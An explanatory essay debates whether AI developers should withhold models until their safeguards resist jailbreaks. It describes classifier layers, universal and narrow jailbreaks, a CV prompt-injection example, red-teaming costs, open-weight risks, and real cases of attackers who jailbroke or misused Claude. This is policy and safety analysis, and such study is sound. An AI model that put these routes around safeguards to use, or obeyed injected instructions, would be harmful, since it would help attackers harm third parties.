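# Should AI models be withheld until their safeguards resist jailbreaks?

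## Jailbreaks and the safeguards they defeat

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, including material on computer security, chemistry and biology. The most capable, called frontier models, can now find unknown flaws in software and write code that exploits them. The companies that run these models do not want to give criminals such help, so they use safeguards, which are all the measures meant to keep harmful answers from users, including the model's training and the staff who close abusive accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block.

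Skilled people keep finding jailbreaks. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had jailbroken every model it had tried. Reporting on the Institute's first two years of testing, the UK government similarly said that safeguards were improving but could still be bypassed in every system tested.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak narrowly as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and works through what they type. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, uses a broader definition in *LLM Jailbreak* that also includes changes to the model's internal parameters. The narrow definition is more useful for questions about release, because a company that learns of a bad prompt can patch its system against it but can do very little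 about someone who edits a private copy of the model.

Prompt injection resembles jailbreaking but has a different victim. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden text in a CV that instructs the model to approve it. The applicant never touches the recruiter's system, and the recruiter, an innocent user, gets a bad result. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the people who may be harmed are third parties.

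Much misuse requires no jailbreak. Many security tasks are dual-use, meaning they serve both attackers and defenders. Scanning code for flaws, for example, can help a company fix them or a thief exploit them. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups by risk. It blocks many requests in the group it calls low-risk dual use but expects to allow many others. This group includes listing the publicly reachable parts of a network and finding flaws that other tools already find. An attacker who asks for this help may get it. Making the safeguards more robust, or harder to defeat, would not prevent this kind of misuse, because they are not set to stop it.

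### One request, four layers

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for working code to break into widely used server software. A hosted model runs on computers the company controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface.

The company first trains the model to decline harmful requests, and the model usually does. The second safeguard is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that flags or blocks harmful material. An input classifier checks the request. When one blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. Finally, the company reviews usage records for patterns of abuse and can ban the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the same sequence of trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact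 detection for that company's models.

Classifiers provide much of the protection against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain how a team at Anthropic built a pair of them, one for requests and one for answers. The team wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules listing kinds of content to permit and to restrict. A model without refusal training then generated example requests and answers of both kinds. The team created more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in known jailbreak styles, and trained the classifiers on the result. The list of permitted content is meant to keep the classifiers from blocking harmless material such as high-school chemistry. If a new danger appears, the team can rewrite the rules and train again. At every word or fragment of a word, the output classifier estimates how likely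 the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system halts the answer once the estimate passes a set level.

That design could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) partly fixed this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that checks the answer together with the request. To limit compute, they first screen all traffic with a lighter classifier, which sends roughly a tenth of it to a more accurate one that needs more compute.

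The case for stacking layers rests partly on arithmetic. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and did so independently, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But that independence is doubtful. NIST warns that detection systems are themselves open to attack and may fail in the same places as the models they monitor. Attackers also search for inputs that defeat every layer at once, rather than sending requests at random.

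A company also has to decide how readily its classifiers should block requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, and says that the company made this band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin means more refusals for legitimate users, but it also means that a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches only requests that were never very dangerous.

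### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin or slightly beyond. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one blocked behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks without the attacker having to redesign it for each one.

Researchers define "universal" differently, so people can agree on what a jailbreak does and still disagree about whether it is universal. Sharma and colleagues require a technique to work on the vast majority of questions in a given domain and to draw out detailed, specific answers, so that the user in effect has a version of the model with no safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues say that a majority of the questions is enough. Both definitions are relative to a domain, so a technique could be universal for chemistry but useless for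 hacking.

The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. An attack on a company's network may involve finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, spreading through the network and stealing data. Suppose that ten of the steps need help that the safeguards block, and that a skilled person takes two days to find a narrow jailbreak (both figures are invented). An attacker with only narrow jailbreaks would need twenty days to find one for each step, and the failed attempts would accumulate in the AI company's records. An attacker using a universal jailbreak would need to find only one. The money, time and skill needed to find a working jailbreak are together called the attack cost, and for a long task it depends heavily on which kind of jailbreak is available. Davies draws the same contrast between a model that says something toxic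 once and a recipe that repeatedly produces accurate, harmful information.

Sharma and colleagues add that someone without scientific training cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, and so needs a reliable, detailed source that covers nearly every question along the way. A universal jailbreak provides one, while a narrow jailbreak leaves the beginner stuck at the next step.

This reasoning applies better to a novice who must follow a long procedure than to an expert hacker, who may need only one good answer. Anthropic allows for this in its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Reviewers may raise a rating because of a single output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Universal jailbreaks deserve most of the attention they get, but a narrow jailbreak can also be serious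 in cybersecurity.

### Dangerous capabilities, uplift and red-teaming

A jailbreak can do only as much harm as the model's abilities allow. An ability that could contribute to severe harm if misused is called a dangerous capability. Companies try to define in advance the capability thresholds, which are the levels of such an ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, defines a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

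A jailbroken model's uplift is how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. It therefore depends on those tools as well as on the model's capability. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could find it, the uplift would have been large. Today the uplift would be zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Since the uplift from a given jailbreak can shrink as other tools improve, any estimate of it needs a date.

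Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before others do. Companies pay people to do this to learn how easily attackers could get at a dangerous capability. To test their first classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, some of them experienced, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It had to make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail the same model would give without safeguards. Nobody managed this in more than 3,000 hours of attempts, although some participants extracted some harmful information.

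NIST points out that tests like this measure weaknesses at one moment and may underestimate what people with more time, more resources or better luck could find. That happened with one of the later systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. No participant in the paid programme found a jailbreak that drew full answers to every question, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

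### Hosted and open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that the company runs the model itself, but a developer can also publish the model's weights. These are the numbers, fixed during training, that the model uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of choices, from models that no outsider can use, through hosted access, to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

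Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it closely and lets people with little money adapt it to their own language or trade. But it also removes most of the protection provided by the layers described above. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that whoever holds the weights can switch off any outside filter, and can undo the trained refusals by training the model a little further on chosen examples. The developer cannot see who is using the model or for what, and cannot take it back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than three million times a month.

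Developers can partly protect a model, even after its weights are released, by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Casper and colleagues report promising results for biology, with some failures. They consider it an open question whether this would work for hacking, because the knowledge attackers need overlaps so closely with what defenders need. They doubt that any safeguard can survive enough further training, and think developers can at most make removing it burdensome. The decision to release an open-weight model therefore depends on what the model can do, and its resistance to jailbreaks is almost irrelevant.

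### A problem older than chatbots

Jailbreaks belong to a family of problems that researchers have studied in neural networks since 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found they could change a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet a network that had recognised it correctly would now label it an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Many also fooled other networks, including some trained on different pictures. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a quick way to produce them and showed that training a network on them reduced its errors but did not eliminate them. More than a decade later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, judged that even this simple version of the problem, with tiny changes to an image, remained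 largely unsolved. They consider jailbreaks harder still, because an attacker can type anything and no one has a formal definition of a harmful answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, also calls adversarial examples a "foundational and unsolved problem", and Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

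Companies have meanwhile continued to build more capable models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, before concluding they were good enough. The dispute is over whether that is the right standard, or whether a company should hold back a more capable model if skilled people can still defeat its safeguards.

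## What a robustness requirement could demand

A robustness requirement is a rule that a company may not train, use or release a model until its safeguards meet a stated level of robustness. People who agree that robustness must come first may still disagree about what level to require, who checks, who has to prove what, what happens to a model that falls short, and whether the company must hold back the whole model or only part of it. The required level causes the most confusion, because a model that passes easily at one level can fail outright at another.

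### Five bars and four models

A rule could set the bar in at least five places:

- Bar A, no jailbreaks: nobody can jailbreak the model at all, even narrowly.
- Bar B, no known universal jailbreak: narrow jailbreaks may exist, but as far as the judge knows, nobody has found a universal one.
- Bar C, a minimum attack cost: an attacker would have to spend more than a set figure, on average, to find a universal jailbreak.
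- Bar D, a limit on residual risk: the harm to expect from misuse of the model, with all its safeguards in place, is below a set limit.
- Bar E, no added risk: the model poses no more risk than models that people can already use.

Bars A, B and C concern only the safeguards, while D and E also depend on what the model could do for an attacker.

Four invented models show how much the choice matters. Model W has weak safeguards but no dangerous capability. Model X has a dangerous capability that no available model matches, and a universal jailbreak that costs $50,000 to find. Model Y has the same capability as X, but testers have found only narrow jailbreaks. Model Z is cheap to jailbreak and has the same capabilities as an existing open-weight model, including the ability to help with some serious attacks. The table uses $30,000 for bar C because *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against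 Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a novice attacker has less than that to spend.

| Bar | W: weak safeguards, harmless | X: dangerous, $50,000 universal jailbreak | Y: dangerous, narrow jailbreaks only | Z: matches an open-weight model, cheap to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No jailbreaks | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| B. No known universal jailbreak | Fails | Fails once someone finds it | Passes | Fails |
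| C. Attack cost above $30,000 | Fails | Passes | Passes if testers have searched hard enough | Fails |
| D. Residual risk below a limit | Passes | Depends on who would pay, and for what | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| E. No more risk than available models | Passes | Fails | Depends on what the jailbreaks unlock | Passes |

All four models fail bar A. Even a trick that gets a harmless request past an overcautious classifier would fail a model. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases if governments treated every developer this way. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute when the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every model it has tried. Bar A is still under consideration. While Fable 5 was offline, the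 software developer Willison quoted a news report that listed a model nobody can jailbreak as one way to end the dispute.

### Harmless models and capability thresholds

Model W fails bars A, B and C, but withholding it would protect nobody, because a jailbroken W could not help anyone do serious damage. The usual remedy is to apply the robustness requirement, which sets how strong safeguards must be, only to models that have crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar distinction. Its "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could cause extreme harm without further safeguards, and its "acceptable training or deployment threshold" determines whether a company may release the model, or train it further, once the safeguards are in place.

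A company has to test both a model's capability and its safeguards, because capability is a poor guide to how well the safeguards hold. Davies reported that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

Telling a W from an X can be difficult, however. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it said that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

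### What counts as universal, and what it costs

Model X, with its $50,000 jailbreak, passes bar B until somebody finds the jailbreak, then fails even though the model has not changed. The verdict also depends on the definition of "universal". Clymer and colleagues use the word only for a technique that makes the model answer any question just as it would without safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a technique as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. A technique that worked on 80% of those requests would make a model fail under the second definition but not the first.

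Whether a model meets a robustness requirement depends partly on who tests it. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Timm and colleagues, who work with the research non-profit FAR.AI, found none when they tested the same model about two months later. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in between, but the FAR.AI team also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be particularly effective against strong safeguards.

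Bar C avoids this all-or-nothing verdict by measuring robustness as the cost of finding a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimated that cost for an imagined attacker with a large pool of ready-made techniques. The attacker tries each technique on eight harmful requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker tests it on about a hundred requests, and the search ends with the first technique that meets the 75% mark. The expected cost is roughly the price of one query multiplied by the number of techniques tried and the number of queries spent on each.

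That figure depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. For cyberattacks using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team estimated a cost of $581 for an attacker who screens techniques this way, and $6,200 for one who gives every technique the full test. If the required minimum were $5,000, the model would fail on the first estimate but pass on the second. Both estimates cover only the price of queries and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out much of the time and skill that a real attack would take.

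If testers have found no universal jailbreak, they can only estimate the minimum cost of finding one. Timm and colleagues found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They were 95% confident that, if one exists, finding it by their method would cost at least $14,200. Under their formula, this minimum rises in proportion to the number of techniques tried without success, so showing that either model meets a $30,000 threshold would take roughly twice as much testing.

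A minimum price also doesn't account for how many people will eventually be able to use a jailbreak. One group could spend $50,000 to break X and post the technique online, where anyone else could use it for free. Anthropic's draft severity scale and the CNAS proposal both factor in how easily other people could obtain the technique.

### Total risk or added risk

Under bar D, the verdict on X depends on who would pay $50,000 and what they could do with the result. The expected harm might be tolerable if only a few thieves would bother, but not if X could help one of them start an epidemic. Older industries set limits on such risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one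 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

AI developers have much less data to support such numbers. Their safety policies mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, and Ziosi and colleagues object that this leaves out much of what determines harm, such as who the attackers are. A developer can also easily promise a limit without showing that its model meets it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Microsoft's policy with aiming to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, but finds no risk modelling in it to show that the safeguards would achieve this.

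Bars D and E differ most on Z, the easily jailbroken model that matches an open-weight one. Z probably fails bar D if that bar's limit covers all the harm people do with Z. It passes bar E, because an attacker whom Z refused could download the open-weight model instead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for models that merely repeat what is already cheap and accessible, but adds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such a baseline. A company that relies on bar E may therefore have little evidence that its model meets it.

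Clymer and colleagues' risk limit falls between the two bars. They take the harm that would happen if the company released its model, subtract the harm that would happen if it didn't, and require the difference to stay below the limit. If the open-weight model would be available even without Z, the difference is almost zero and Z passes.

The result therefore depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research centre GovAI, lists several in use, including human performance, the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with 2023-level technology or with the riskiest models already available. Z would add a great deal of risk relative to the 2023 baseline.

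European transport regulators apply a rule much like bar E, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing ones. In AI, new models are often compared with the riskiest one available, so a single careless release weakens the requirement for every developer. GovAI notes that some companies' policies already allow weaker protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weak ones. Increases in risk that seem negligible can also compound. If each new model could be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases would make the risk about 2.6 times as large. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

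Bar E helps decide whether withholding a particular model would do any good, but not how much total risk is acceptable, which is what bar D is for. Y's narrow jailbreaks show why a judge might want both. If those jailbreaks unlock only what other models already offer, as Anthropic said of those reported for Fable 5, they are no reason to withhold Y. If one of them lets an expert find a critical flaw that no other model can find, Y fails bar E and could also fail bar D.

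### Judges, proof and penalties

A company that follows its own safety policy is judging itself. In aviation, the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. CNAS would give a similar role to two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

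The evidence will often be inconclusive, so the rule also has to assign the burden of proof. Clymer and colleagues put it on the developer, who must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below the limit. Among other things, the developer must show that the people who tested the safeguards had more skill than the expected attackers and at least the same resources. Similarly, under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as above a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of and may create a false sense of safety.

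If the burden of proof falls on critics instead, an untested model passes bar B automatically. A model may also pass because the company never heard about a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

The penalty for failing can matter as much as the standard itself, since a strict standard with a gentle penalty may disrupt a company less than a loose one that triggers an immediate recall. If a model fails before release, the developer delays the release. If it fails afterward, Clymer and colleagues would give the developer a month to repair the safeguards before risk passes the limit, with restricted access as the last resort. In their simulation, which used example figures, a universal jailbreak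 suddenly defeated every safeguard, and the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices needed that long to make progress. They concede that a month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days. CNAS proposes responses that grow with severity, from patching the jailbreak to admitting only users with verified identities to ending public access.

### Holding back release and holding back training

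A company can withhold some of a model's abilities and release the rest. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but expects to keep blocking some abilities, including writing code that exploits software flaws, until it can better restrict them to users it trusts. A company can also release a model only to vetted users. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. Model X might be acceptable on those terms, because its $50,000 jailbreak would matter far less if only fifty security firms, whose identities the company had checked, could try it.

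Jailbreak risk comes from giving outsiders access to a model. It grows with the number of people who have access, and a company that hosts its own model can end that access. Weak safeguards are therefore a direct reason to delay release but only an indirect reason to delay training, and a ban on training would need further justification. Testers also cannot attack the safeguards of a model that does not exist yet, so a rule against training would have to rely on how well earlier models' safeguards held, or else stop training partway to test the unfinished model.

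Robustness to jailbreaks offers almost no protection against theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights is in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Preventing theft requires better security, and Anthropic's 2025 policy accordingly had one standard for resisting misuse and another for keeping weights away from thieves. The company has since cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable attackers' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". Someone who takes that judgement seriously has a reason to oppose training a very dangerous model, even if nobody could jailbreak it.

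Insiders could also misuse a model. Staff may have access to it long before its public safeguards are ready, and they may not need a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' method compares the safeguarded model with a version trained to answer every request, so a company that follows it has an unguarded version on its own computers. Outsiders know little about how companies decide on internal use, and Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack formal rules for it. Access controls and records of use address this danger more directly than a ban on training, but only if companies have them.

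The last argument for applying a requirement before training is commercial pressure. Once a company has paid to train a model, it has a strong incentive to release it and to read any ambiguous test result in the model's favour. A rule that applied before training would take effect before the money was spent. Anthropic hoped its original policy would lead staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training new models as well as for launching them. It reports that it built better classifiers because of the policy. This is some evidence that a binding condition speeds up work on safeguards, but it is the company's own assessment, and a condition on release alone might have had the same effect.

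## The argument for withholding models until safeguards hold

The case for a robustness requirement has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model would give attackers serious uplift.
2. Its safeguards are all that separates the public from that uplift.
3. Determined attackers can defeat those safeguards.
4. The harm could be severe and irreversible, and it would fall on people who had no say in the release.
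5. So the company should not release the model until its safeguards hold.

"Hold" could mean any of the five bars, and the people who make the argument want different ones.

In its May 2026 editorial *From cyber-security to biosecurity*, The Economist called on governments to limit access to systems that might enable bioterrorism until scientists invent better safeguards. It did not specify how robust those safeguards must be. But it would restrict only models that could do grave harm, and would still let responsible researchers use AI, so its position is closest to bar D, the limit on residual risk.

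The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants governments to license the most powerful AI systems, as they do nuclear reactors and commercial aircraft. According to Tech Defused's summary of a newspaper column by Russell, developers would have to meet minimum safety standards before they could build and release such a system. This is also a version of bar D. Russell has suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to perhaps one in 100 million per year. He worries mainly about AI that escapes human control, but a limit on total risk would also cover jailbreaks.

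FAR.AI has made two proposals. *Illusory Safety* (2025) urged society to define an acceptable level of risk and act before models cross it, which is bar D again. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a more modest Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand using only defences that other developers already run. Governments could require the models they buy to meet it. This standard resembles bar B but covers only known kinds of attack, and a company that failed it would lose public contracts but could still release its model.

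None of them asks for bar A. The US government came closer in June 2026, when it shut down access to Fable 5 over an alleged narrow jailbreak, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

### Serious uplift

The evidence for uplift is weaker in biology than in hacking. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to GPT-5 at release, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic also applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. A sceptic can fairly reply that the companies have shown only that they are unsure. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill, whom Willison quoted in September 2026, asked for a biologist to weigh in and complained that talk of bioweapons leaves people to fill in the missing details with fear.

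The Next Web reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users began asking about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model, and that experts in biology and terrorism judged some of the information they received dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. But the experts' assessment doesn't show whether those users could have found the same information elsewhere or acted on it.

A better reply to Cantrill is that proof of serious uplift may come too late. The long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and the next most convincing evidence would be an actual attack. For biology, the premise should probably be only that a model might give serious uplift.

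The evidence on hacking is more direct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-5.6 Sol attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task. The model completed the task in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Real company networks are larger and more complex, but the Institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in.

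### Misuse in 2025 and 2026

Criminals and spies have also used models in real attacks. In summer 2025, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for nearly every stage of a large extortion scheme. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the criminal let the model choose which data to steal and work out how much ransom to demand.

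In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a spying operation that the company linked to China, in which the attackers used Claude to automate large parts of the work. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that they targeted government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a small number of them.

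The clearest case of a jailbreak leading to a large theft began the following month. *Claude Jailbroken To Attack Mexican Government Agencies*, by the security firm CovertSwarm, describes an attacker who jailbroke Claude, also used ChatGPT, and stole 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican agencies in about a month. The stolen data included taxpayer records and employees' login details.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another break-in, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A lone hacktivist who attacked European political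 parties and the firms that serve them took about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions.

These thefts did real harm, but how much AI helped the attackers is harder to establish. Anthropic judges this by how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of an attack, and concludes that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible given how fast the attacks were, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done without Claude. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases, and it can describe only the misuse it detects.

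*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of real misuse with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) highlights the study's finding that, of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned, 67.3% had used AI for attack tools such as malware. The figure measures how common this use was among banned accounts, but not how much AI improved the tools.

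Some attackers didn't need a jailbreak. The hacktivist worked for a month with stolen keys, the codes that let a paying customer's software use a model, so the activity appeared to come from the customer. Other attackers hid the purpose of their requests. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used Fable or Mythos, its most heavily guarded models. Better resistance to jailbreaks would have stopped some of this misuse, but better account security and monitoring might have stopped as much.

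In the weapons cases, what users attempted is more alarming than what they achieved. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. A researcher outside the US spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept that work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In another case, a customer of an illicit reseller used the stronger Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application for research on relatives of smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the research had legitimate uses. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm or treat the cases as signs of an imminent biological threat.

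### Barriers other than safeguards

FAR.AI calls safeguards "the main barrier" between a model's most dangerous skills and someone who wants to misuse them. This is more defensible than calling them the only barrier, because a would-be bioterrorist also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a hacker needs a victim who has not yet fixed the flaw. If one model refuses, an attacker may also turn to a rival or an open-weight model. Anthropic found that the developer of a service for life scientists, many of them virologists, had built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude refused them.

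Supporters of withholding usually reply that the other barriers are also weak. Quillette (2026) describes a test in which students ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work. Thirty-six suppliers shipped them. Only one firm noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

The test undermines any plan that relies on suppliers to catch what a jailbroken model lets through. But it also supports the case for better screening of DNA orders, which would protect people whichever model an attacker used. Only a weaker version of the second premise holds up, which is that safeguards are one of a few barriers and may be the hardest one for some attackers to get past.

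### Determined attackers

The best reason to doubt that attackers can defeat safeguards is that professional testers have advantages criminals lack. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. But OpenAI had given the testers the exact wording of its policies, live feedback from the classifiers and access to the monitoring system's reasoning. An attacker without that information would presumably need longer.

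However, criminals can take as long as they like, and once one of them succeeds, the rest can buy the result. Google has described an underground service called Xanthorox that is advertised as running its own model but relies on jailbroken commercial ones, so its customers don't need to know how to jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who have used jailbreaks, and reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help with weapons and attack plans. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

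The third premise is therefore well supported for models with ordinary safeguards. For the best-guarded models, most of the public evidence comes from testers, and a serious attacker who bypassed the safeguards would have strong reason not to reveal it.

### Severe harm and the chain of steps

The fourth premise is that a company earns money from a release, while misuse can harm people who never used the product. Lawsuits could partly correct this by making the company pay for damage, but no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Companies may also try to limit what they owe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to restrict developers' liability for mass harm, and later walked back its support.

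OpenAI's main objection is that a jailbreak alone isn't enough to cause a catastrophe, because severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. It says its safeguards put obstacles along the whole chain, so an attacker who gets past one will still meet others. Serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the company says, the model would perform worse and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, also thinks the Fable 5 jailbreak probably wasn't a practical problem, because an attacker needs more than knowledge of a weakness in code to do damage with it.

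Whether the difficulty rises that steeply depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack needs 50 exchanges and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards (both figures are invented). If a single failure ends the attack, perhaps because the company bans the account, the chance of completing all 50 is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. If the attacker can retry each failed exchange, the attack takes about 56 exchanges on average. Needing many exchanges offers strong protection only when failures are hard to recover from, and stolen keys and resold accounts make recovery easy.

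A universal jailbreak also works at every step where the model can help. In its own tests, OpenAI found one that barely reduced the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded at 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10% of the time at first, and OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards until the attack failed every time. The jailbreaks that the UK Institute found also worked on long tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

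OpenAI's objection is strongest for the parts of an attack that happen outside the model. A jailbreak does not supply money or hardware, or guarantee that the attacker will go unnoticed. This is a good reason to reject bar A, but a much weaker reason to tolerate a universal jailbreak. Some disasters also need few further steps once they have begun. For example, OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios includes a flaw in widely used software that would let an attack spread by itself.

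### An invented calculation

Expected harm is the product of several quantities. As an invented example, suppose that ten groups want to use a model for a mass-casualty attack. Each has a 50% chance of finding a working jailbreak, a jailbreak raises a group's chance of success by one percentage point, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people.

10 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 500 expected deaths

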